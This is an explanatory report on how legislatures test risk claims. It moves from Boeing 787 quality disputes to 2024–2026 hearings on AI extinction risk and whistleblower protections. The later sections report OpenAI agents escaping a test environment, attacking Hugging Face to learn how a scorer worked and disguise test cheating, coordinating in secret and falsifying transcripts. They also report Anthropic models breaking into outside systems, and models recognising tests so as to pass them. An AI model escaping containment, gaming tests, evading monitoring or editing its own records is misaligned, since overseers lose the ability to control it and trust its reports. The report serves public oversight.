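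Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published two memos on problems they could document. *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee's Inquiry into Boeing's Safety and Quality Practices* (2024) covers defective parts and missing inspections. It describes how the FAA checked a complaint from John Barnett, a quality manager at the 787 factory, that the plant was losing track of defective parts. Investigators could settle this factual claim by counting, and the FAA's 2017 review of the records confirmed that 53 parts were missing.

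The second memo, *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), drew on an FAA audit of the 737. An auditor saw a mechanic measure a door gap with a one-inch piece of ruler that he kept in his wallet and had used for at least three years. This makes Salehpour's complaints about measurement easier to believe, but the audit covered a different aircraft. Neither memo assessed the 787's fuselage gaps, and the subcommittee appears never to have published a finding on them.

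### What the FAA has found since

Boeing pointed out that the FAA had approved its solution to the gap problem in 2022, according to Kuwait Times. The approval is some evidence that the solution was sound, but it was not fully independent, because the FAA was judging Boeing's analysis. In October 2024, the Transportation Department's inspector general also found weaknesses that limited the FAA's ability to identify and resolve Boeing's production problems, and made 16 recommendations (DOT OIG, 2024).

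In August 2026, the FAA found a danger from shim gaps on some 787s. Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026) covers splice plates where the wings meet the body. Boeing had investigated manufacturing errors there and concluded that gaps might exceed the limits, and that high forces pulling the parts together might start fatigue cracks at the fastener holes. The FAA called this an "unsafe condition" because undetected cracks could weaken the wing structure until the aircraft could no longer fly safely. It ordered repeated inspections, including ultrasonic ones, and estimated that they would affect 17 aircraft registered in the United States and take up to 286 hours of work each time.

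This is very close to the mechanism Salehpour described. It means Boeing and the FAA both now accept that oversized gaps and excessive force can endanger a 787. But these are not the joints he named, and they carry different loads. The order followed an investigation of assembly errors, not a discovery of cracks, and Air Data News cautioned against reading the order as a finding about the whole fleet.

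The FAA has found other faults in 787s. In 2025 it ordered airlines to replace floor-beam fittings made of the wrong material (FAA, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, 2025). In November 2026 it ordered inspections because records of some production checks were missing, which raised concern that lightning could ignite a fuel tank (Ryan, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*, 2026). These faults support Salehpour's general criticism of Boeing's quality control, but they aren't evidence about the fuselage joints. The crash of an Air India 787 in June 2025, which killed 260 people, isn't evidence about the joints either. The investigators' preliminary report described both engines losing their fuel supply just after take-off, not a structural failure.

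By late 2026, the FAA had published no conclusion about the fuselage joints that Salehpour named, so the technical question remained publicly unresolved. Flight experience won't resolve it soon either, because a 787 delivered in 2014 and flown 600 times a year won't reach 11,800 flights until about 2034.

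## AI researchers testify about extinction risk, 2024 to 2026

On 17 September 2024, five months after he chaired the hearing on the 787, Senator Richard Blumenthal chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI. As with the 787, critics feared a disaster that had not happened. The subcommittee heard testimony from four people who had worked for AI companies or sat on the board of one.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who had voted in 2023 to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that the leading companies were entirely serious about building artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term roughly means a system as capable as a person at most intellectual work. She said many of the companies' staff expected AGI within 20 years, and some within three. William Saunders, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI, thought AGI within three years was plausible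 and said nobody knew how to keep such a system under control. The other two witnesses focused on nearer problems. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired as co-leader of its ethical AI team, wanted developers to study how people might use or misuse a system before releasing it. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, called voluntary self-regulation a myth.

Anyone could have checked one of Saunders's claims in minutes. He said that OpenAI's newest model, o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and OpenAI had written the same in its safety report five days earlier. He also said that for long periods, weak security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models. Access records and old security reviews could have confirmed or refuted this second claim, but the subcommittee appears never to have published a finding. His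 AGI forecast runs until September 2027.

A year after the hearing, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican in 2024, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models for government testing. In September 2026, The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that Congress had discussed AI for three years without passing an AI law.

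### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). That summer, both companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

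Coxon's main fear was loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Developers don't write out a model's behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the model scores well in training, then test it to see whether it does what they intended, which they call alignment. A test is less useful if the model can recognise it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a safe model passes a test 95 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 19 per cent. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is safe by five. But if the unsafe model recognises nine tests in ten, and behaves well whenever it does, it passes about 92 per cent of the time:

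0.9 + (0.1 × 0.19) = 0.919.

A pass now multiplies the odds by only about 1.03 (0.95 ÷ 0.919), so it provides almost no evidence. Coxon said in Axios' *Scoop* that models' awareness of being tested was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

In the most widely repeated sentence of his posts, Coxon wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. This is a factual claim about what his colleagues believed, although it sounds like a forecast. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, confirmed it the same week. He wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," and put his own estimate above 10 per cent within a decade, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees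 were generally more worried. A legislature could test both statements with an anonymous survey of staff. An open letter in July, in which about 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government for tools to pace automated AI development, gives some indication of the answer.

Coxon's finances make it easier to believe he was sincere. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested and shortly before the company planned to go public, so he had nothing to gain financially from making its technology sound powerful. He kept shares in OpenAI, a competitor, but he had criticised both companies.

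His short stay raises more doubt about how much he could know. Four months is not long to learn how a company makes decisions, though he had done about three years of research across the two firms. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected pressure to race to make companies cut corners later. So he was not accusing Anthropic of a specific breach, and an investigator looking for one would have had little to start from.

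### Who agreed and who didn't

Hubinger and Marks are good witnesses to what Anthropic's staff believe, but they add less on whether the belief is correct, because they share an employer, and probably much of their evidence, with Coxon. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, looks more independent, and he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He had already published an estimate of a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover in 2023, so his warning was less of a change of mind than Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) implies when it describes him as someone who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe. He had probably changed his mind most about how soon the danger would arrive.

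Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's risks, called a 10 per cent chance of human extinction "a not unreasonable estimate".

The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" and said that the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could reduce the harms. The Pentagon was in a court dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Michael's reported remarks include no technical reason to think developers can control the systems. President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, and later called such fears a "hoax". David Sacks, who chaired the president's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic's share sale halted until someone had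 investigated Coxon's claims. He was right that someone should investigate them, but halting the sale would not have determined who was qualified to do so.

Members of Congress reacted quickly. Senator Mark Kelly said Washington had to "wake up", Senator Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of the House. Representative Lori Trahan promoted the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to establish oversight of advanced models. Another bill would have paused advanced AI development until safety rules existed.

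Senator Bernie Sanders, who also wanted a pause, arranged a private, one-hour briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The speakers were Hinton; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. No AI company was due to speak. In 2023, by contrast, the Senate held forums where technology executives explained what rules they could accept. Cotra was probably the most useful choice, because she could describe evidence she had examined herself. But all three speakers were worried about AI, and senators who wanted to hear the opposing case would have had to make it themselves, which the Senate could have avoided by inviting one well-informed sceptic.

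### New York City questions the companies

New York's City Council was the legislature that got the companies to testify under oath. Its speaker, Julie Menin, wrote to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (the merged company that includes Elon Musk's AI business) in mid-September. Meta agreed to come. Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public'*, reports that Google and Anthropic declined by the 25 September deadline, and that Menin then authorised subpoenas for every company except Meta. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed the following Sunday, the day before the Council was due to serve the subpoenas. SpaceXAI didn't reply and received one. According to Tissera (2026), in *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk's SpaceXAI*, this was the first time Menin had used her subpoena power as speaker.

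On 5 October, all 51 New York City Council members sat as one committee for the first time since 2022. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* records 106 speakers in just over ten hours, an average of less than six minutes each. The members also had ten bills to consider. Menin's bill would require any AI system sold or deployed in the city to have outside validation and a switch that lets a human shut it down.

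Coxon testified voluntarily and in person. The other two former researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, testified remotely and under subpoena (Stan, 2026, *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'*). A subpoena can help even a willing witness, because someone bound by a confidentiality agreement is usually safer answering a legal order than volunteering.

Coxon told the Council that "on the current path" humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, and that this "could end in human extinction". He said that by the end of his own work he had been trying to "automate" himself, that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies, and that people "do not check it that carefully anymore".

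Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he thought he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. He said the companies were already poor at noticing when a model is misaligned and would soon get much worse. He called the field "more like psychology than engineering" because developers train these systems and do not really design them. He cited the Hugging Face attack, saying that the agents involved had reasonable-looking scores on their alignment tests but coordinated in secret, and that OpenAI took days to find out.

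Turner had left Google DeepMind in June over a contract with the Pentagon. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Most of his evidence, however, concerned something he had seen. He had sent Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter, who, by Turner's account, did not finish evaluating them before Google signed. This testimony bears on whether a legislature can rely on a company's internal checks, but it doesn't support Turner's estimate of takeover risk because it was about how a company had made a decision.

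### What the companies answered

*NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that three of the four company witnesses were policy staff. The fourth was Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models. Menin asked each of the four to quantify the risk in the worst case.

None of the witnesses gave a probability of extinction. BKReader's *AI Could 'End in Human Extinction'* paraphrases Shane Cahill of Meta as not having "the precise quantifiable framework" to hand, an answer Menin called "troubling at best". Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said, "I don't know," then argued that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". Menin called this reply "flippant at best".

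Dwyer's answer was more useful than Menin acknowledged. Izaguirre (2026) quotes the rest of it in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*. Dwyer said companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" for keeping them under human control. If OpenAI follows that rule, it should have such a case in writing for every model it is training. A committee can ask for the document, check when the company wrote it, and send it to outside specialists. Members would learn far more from that than from a policy executive's percentage.

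Still, people at the companies had been more willing to give estimates elsewhere. Hubinger had published his figure a month earlier, and in 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said at a public event that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". These were personal opinions, and a company may have no agreed number. But the Council could reasonably have asked Graham whether he accepted his colleagues' estimates.

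SpaceXAI did not appear until a second hearing on 16 October, where a former employee, Devin Kim, testified against it. Kim, who says the company fired him for raising safety concerns, said that only three of its 200 technical staff had worked on AI safety training while he was there. SpaceXAI sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a government affairs manager. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports that she testified under oath that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and allegations. Even when witnesses testify under oath, a company can avoid a question by sending someone who doesn't know the answer. In American civil lawsuits, a company that receives notice of the topics has to prepare its witness on what the organisation knows, and a council could demand the same.

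Menin also tested a claim herself, without needing an expert. She showed that Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, could produce a sexualised image of her within seconds. The company's witness did not directly address the images.

### Six statements and how to test them

The table below sorts six statements from the two New York hearings.

| Statement | Kind of claim | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Three of SpaceXAI's 200 technical staff worked on safety training (Kim) | Fact | Staff lists and job assignments, once both sides agree what counts as safety training |
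| Google signed its Pentagon contract before its executives had finished evaluating Turner's proposals | Fact | The contract date, emails, and testimony from Dafoe and Larter |
| AI writes most of the companies' code, and people don't check it carefully (Coxon) | Fact, then technical judgement | Code records and review times, then a trial with planted errors |
| The companies are poor at noticing misalignment (Kokotajlo) | Technical judgement | A blind trial using models with hidden flaws |
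| They will soon get much worse at it (Kokotajlo) | Forecast | The same trial, repeated every year |
| Humanity will more likely than not lose control on the current path (Coxon) | Forecast | No existing record; only the reasoning and the forecaster's earlier predictions |

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a small trial of the kind that would test Kokotajlo's judgement (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). They trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model but couldn't examine its internals or training data, failed. A trial with one planted flaw can't show how often companies miss real ones, especially in newer models that recognise tests. But the result gives legislatures a reason to ask what access an outside examiner will have, since an examiner who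 can only chat with a model may miss what an insider could find.

The third statement is also worth pursuing, because the company's own records will show whether reviewers approve thousands of lines of AI-written code in a few minutes. A short review could still be adequate for simple changes, so whether reviewers catch the planted errors would matter more than how long they take.

### What a personal probability tells a legislator

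A personal probability expresses how strongly someone believes something, like the odds at which that person would accept a bet. Hubinger's "above 10 per cent" is not a measured frequency, since there is no set of earlier civilisations in which to count how many were destroyed by AI. A legislator can learn from the number that someone with access to frontier models considers extinction a real possibility, and roughly how worried that person is, but not what the estimate is based on.

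The published figures also refer to different events. Hubinger's was for the death of all humans within ten years. Turner's was for an AI takeover, and Coxon's was for loss of control, with no date. Those estimates can agree even though the numbers differ. If the chance of losing control is 50 per cent, and one such loss in five would kill everyone, the chance of extinction is

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10 per cent.

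Coxon's phrase "on the current path" matters as well. If governments change the path and nothing terrible happens, his forecast won't have been wrong.

Experience will be slow to discriminate between the forecasters. Suppose a legislator finds Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent and a sceptic's estimate of 1 per cent equally credible. After ten years in which humanity survives, the credence in Hubinger's figure should be

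0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) = 0.48,

so it has fallen only from 50 to 48 per cent. And if the worst happened, nobody would be around to give Hubinger the credit.

Dwyer had a point that the exact figure may not affect whether the risk is acceptable. One per cent of eight billion people is 80 million, and no legislature would knowingly accept such a risk from any other product. The figure matters more when members must decide how much to give up to reduce the risk, for instance by delaying medical research that relies on AI.

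Members voting on a bill should ask how much it would change the probability of extinction. One witness might put the risk at 50 per cent but think a city law would make no difference, while another puts it at 5 per cent and thinks the law would halve it. Only the second has given members a reason to vote for the law, even though the first is more frightening. Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner could all have answered this question for Menin's bills, and their answers would have been easier to debate than their estimates of the overall risk.

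Legislators can also ask for forecasts that can be checked before the next election. For example, a company could state the probability that, within a year, one of its models will enter an outside system without permission and go unnoticed for more than a day. Insiders could give their own estimates confidentially. After a few years of asking such questions, a committee would know whose estimates to take seriously.

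In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which anticipated much of how chatbots and the industry developed. This record is a reason to listen to him about the pace of progress, but it is weaker evidence about whether AI will escape control, which depends on different things.

### The case against the forecasts

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against using numerical estimates of extinction risk. They describe three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from physical laws, as astronomers do for an asteroid's path, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is to rely on forecasters' judgement, which people can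 trust only after checking it against similar events, and there are hardly any of these for rare catastrophes. In their view, expressing the result as a percentage makes a guess look more precise than it is.

This is a strong objection to writing a law around "10 per cent", but it does not show that the risk is low, because "negligible" is also a guess made without the missing evidence.

The forecasters also disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts in AI and other risks gave a median estimate of 3 per cent for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on ordinary political and economic questions, gave 0.38 per cent, and months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Both groups thought AI was unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The experts gave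 this an 8.6 per cent chance and the superforecasters only 2.3 per cent. That result counts against the superforecasters, whom a legislator might otherwise prefer for their record and their distance from the industry.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill all humans. The insiders' authority is limited on this question, because training language models doesn't make someone an expert on epidemics, food supplies or nuclear war. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, found in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that extinction would be extremely difficult to bring about, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. An AI would also have to survive without people to maintain its machines. The researchers still couldn't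 rule out extinction, particularly through engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. Marcus's objection is therefore stronger against extinction than against loss of control, which could be disastrous without killing everyone.

Members of the UK Parliament had heard the forecast earlier, from academics. In January 2023 Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, told a Commons committee that superhuman AI "could kill everyone". The committee later named twelve challenges that AI posed to government, including the existential challenge. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee concluded that concerns about existential risk were exaggerated and should not distract ministers from more immediate problems. Both committees had heard from competent people, but neither had a way to determine how likely extinction was. The Lords could defend their priorities without settling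 that question, but their evidence could not support calling the concerns exaggerated.

### Legal protection for AI insiders

The forecasts are hardest to check, so a legislature will depend on insiders bringing it facts. Those insiders have patchy protection in the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, but Congress had not passed it by September 2026. The bill would protect employees and contractors who tell Congress, a regulator or their own managers about a breach of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger". The 1989 Act for federal employees uses the same phrase. Saunders's claim about OpenAI's security would easily qualify under the bill, but Coxon's undated warning would be a weaker case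 under both the bill and the 1989 Act.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident, and it explicitly includes a model evading its developer's control. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell employees who use it how the company is responding.

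But SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not be covered. The law protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company, so it doesn't clearly cover someone who goes straight to a city council. An older California law does protect employees who testify before a public body, if they reasonably believe they are revealing a violation of law.

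New York's proposal, Menin's Introduction 2605, would add a reward for whistleblowers, who would receive part of the fines from AI companies that break the law. WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* calls the scheme the first of its kind in the country. The reward might compensate someone for lost shares, but it depends on a violation and a fine, so a forecast of extinction would not qualify on its own, even if it were correct. Kim might qualify if his allegations led to a fine.

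In November 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reported new demands from senators after more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic described growing alarm there. Kelly wanted independent examiners in the companies "now", Sanders wanted a pause, and Senator Brian Schatz attacked the idea of waiting until the next year. The sources had spoken to reporters, and members of Congress could not question them.

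The European Union offers insiders a clearer way to report concerns. It opened a confidential reporting channel to its AI Office in November 2025, and since August 2026 its general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects current and former employees and contractors. If an employer takes action against them after they report, it has to prove that it had another reason. They can go public if the authorities don't act in time or if the danger is imminent. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. An insider in Europe who thinks a company has skipped that assessment can therefore report the omission without having to persuade anyone that AI threatens human extinction.

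## Congress and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, 2026

Seven weeks before Jacob Coxon warned about what AI might do, OpenAI disclosed something its AI had already done. In July 2026, agents that the company was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task over many steps, using software tools as it goes.)

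Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July, a day after it found evidence that its own agents had carried it out. The companies, rather than a whistleblower, had revealed the attack, so members of Congress started with an event that both companies acknowledged. They wanted to know when OpenAI's staff had first noticed the agents misbehaving, why the tests had continued, and what else the agents had done. These were questions of fact, but OpenAI held most of the records needed to answer them.

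### What OpenAI published

At first OpenAI said little. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions by saying the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report and published a 37-page one on 26 August.

In its report, OpenAI admitted that it had not known about the breach for about a week and that its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). It also conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. A company has little reason to invent such damaging admissions, so Congress could fairly rely on them. The report's omissions were a bigger problem, since OpenAI left out the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents and included no code. Hugging Face's own report,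 published four weeks earlier and a few pages shorter, had included both code and evidence from its systems.

The most serious disagreement was about who knew what. According to a letter by Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat in the House, OpenAI's report acknowledges that an internal team saw the models communicating without authorisation in late May, but that nobody escalated the matter. Senator Josh Hawley put it more strongly in a letter quoted in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026), writing that OpenAI "knew" by May and that in early July its leadership approved restarting the tests without understanding what the agents were doing.

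OpenAI had a reporting problem if a few engineers saw the messages and told nobody senior, but if executives had heard about the messages and went ahead with the restart anyway, the problem was their judgement. A committee could find out which happened, without anyone who understands AI, by reading the team's emails to its managers and whatever the executives read before they approved the restart.

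Reporters added a few facts. The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* cites a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been off during earlier OpenAI tests. But reporters depended on their sources and on what the companies released, and many repeated an explanation of the attack that turned out to be wrong.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had said in July that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Three outside researchers corrected this account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to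 produce the answers themselves. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate.

The correction matters for deciding what OpenAI should fix. A company whose agents were stealing answers might respond only by hiding the answers better, which would have done nothing here.

The researchers worked on OpenAI's premises on 29–31 July, 5–6 August and 15–16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate.

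At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could easily miss relevant agents. When the researchers noted that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To estimate how much was still missing, the researchers picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had slightly over 90 per cent of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

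Any committee that receives a large batch of records could use the same check if it has two sets of records that should match and someone able to compare them.

### The terms of the review

OpenAI chose the dates the review would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. The review therefore left out the agents' use of other message boards during training, which began in May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

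On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The researchers agreed not to examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned remedies would help. So Congress could not learn from the review whether such an attack was likely to happen again.

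OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published version. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. It also cut some context about how it had trained and used the main model, citing intellectual property. METR stated at the front of the review that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the review's conclusions.

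OpenAI and METR released their reports on the same day. METR's researchers had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside the terms of their work. OpenAI had used some of METR's findings, so where the two reports agree, they may be relying on the same evidence rather than confirming each other independently.

The month before, METR had described what outsiders would need for a thorough investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares those needs with what the researchers got.

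| What METR said a thorough investigation needs | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | One model, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Transcripts covering most of the message board's activity for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, since the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
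| Weeks or months | Six days |

The most serious gap was the absence of the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, which was a sensible precaution because the model had just helped to break into another company. But this meant nobody outside OpenAI could test whether it would do the same again, or something worse, in a similar situation.

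### Records that the agents could change

A small team could not have read every record even if it had them all. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Suppose the average was three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 150 hours to read one transcript and 195,000 hours, or about a hundred working years, to read 1,300 transcripts.

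The researchers therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also supplied the other 5 per cent of the attackers. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time. It missed a large amount of data for one draft chart, and another time it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies, but they couldn't rule them out.

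The records were also open to doubt, so a legislator who demands the logs should ask whether the AI could have edited them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had made as experiments. The researchers found only small, obvious falsifications and saw no sign that an agent had rewritten its history on a large scale. They thought they would have noticed some intermediate attempts if any agent had got that far. But the agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems after 13 July, and some of the researchers' data came from a copy made on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered that copy but couldn't rule it out.

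### Was it an investigation?

Axios called the outside team's work incomplete and limited in scope. Senator Richard Blumenthal told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the failures (Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026)). Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, wrote that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the attack had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent", and that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it.

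The critics are right that this was not a full investigation, but METR called it "brief" in the title and described its limits at length. The criticism is a weaker reason to doubt what the researchers did find. OpenAI let them return twice to fill gaps they had complained about, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to hide the agents' conduct that week. Several findings, such as the number of agents that joined the attack, were also embarrassing to OpenAI.

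A subtler problem is that METR needs AI companies to let it in again. Its researchers wrote in a footnote that they were conscious they might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. A reviewer with a legal right of access wouldn't have had to consider that risk.

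### Letters that nobody has to answer

Casar led the House response. On 10 August he and Representative Doris Matsui sent OpenAI a letter with 29 signatures, and a separate letter to Anthropic had 22 signatures. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems in three incidents during tests. The signatories asked how the agents had got out, how the companies had been monitoring them and what had changed since. In the letter to OpenAI, they also complained that the company had not released the relevant logs, and called for hearings and a full investigation (Office of Representative Casar).

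On the same day, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings at once. The 19 signatories wanted the heads of the largest AI companies to answer questions under oath and independent experts to testify.

They had to ask because Democrats were in the minority. As The Next Web explained, members of the minority cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. Those decisions belonged to Johnson and the Republican committee chairs. A company that receives a letter from the minority can answer only part of it, or none, without risking contempt. The law against false statements to Congress covers inquiries that a committee has authorised, so it may not apply to the reply either. Rapallo (2026) complains in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* that debate about what a minority party should do has been vague about the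 tools it has. Casar's main tool was publicity, since he could publish his questions and point out which ones a company had not answered.

According to a follow-up letter from Representative Casar's office, OpenAI answered by referring to its conference presentation, blog post and technical reports, and to the work of METR and Redwood. OpenAI had chosen the dates of the outside review it offered Congress and could redact the text.

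Anthropic replied on 24 August with more detail. The earliest of its three incidents had happened in April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In one incident, its model Mythos 5 recognised that its next action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself that they were simulated.

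Casar called the reply insufficient on 2 September. He wrote that Anthropic had released no logs and had not fully answered most of the questions, including how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits. He set a new deadline of 15 September.

Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents, or about one in 47,000. In his best question, Casar asked what period, models and kinds of test those runs covered. If only 1,000 of them gave the model any chance of reaching an outside system, the rate among those would be 3 in 1,000, which is 141 times as high. Nobody outside the company could tell which rate was closer to the truth.

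He was also right about Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented all three incidents. Outsiders could test this technical judgement by repeating the incidents with the safeguards on, but they would need the logs. Some of his other demands were weaker. He wanted Anthropic to commit to guardrails that would guarantee no recurrence, which no honest engineer could promise. If the company had sent him logs on the scale of OpenAI's, his office could not have read them.

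### The Senate takes it up

Hawley was better placed because he belonged to the Republican majority and chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. He opened an investigation of OpenAI with a letter dated 9 September, citing "new, disturbing evidence" (Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). He asked 16 questions, requested a wide range of documents and gave Altman until 1 October to respond. He complained that OpenAI's report had "redacted many important details".

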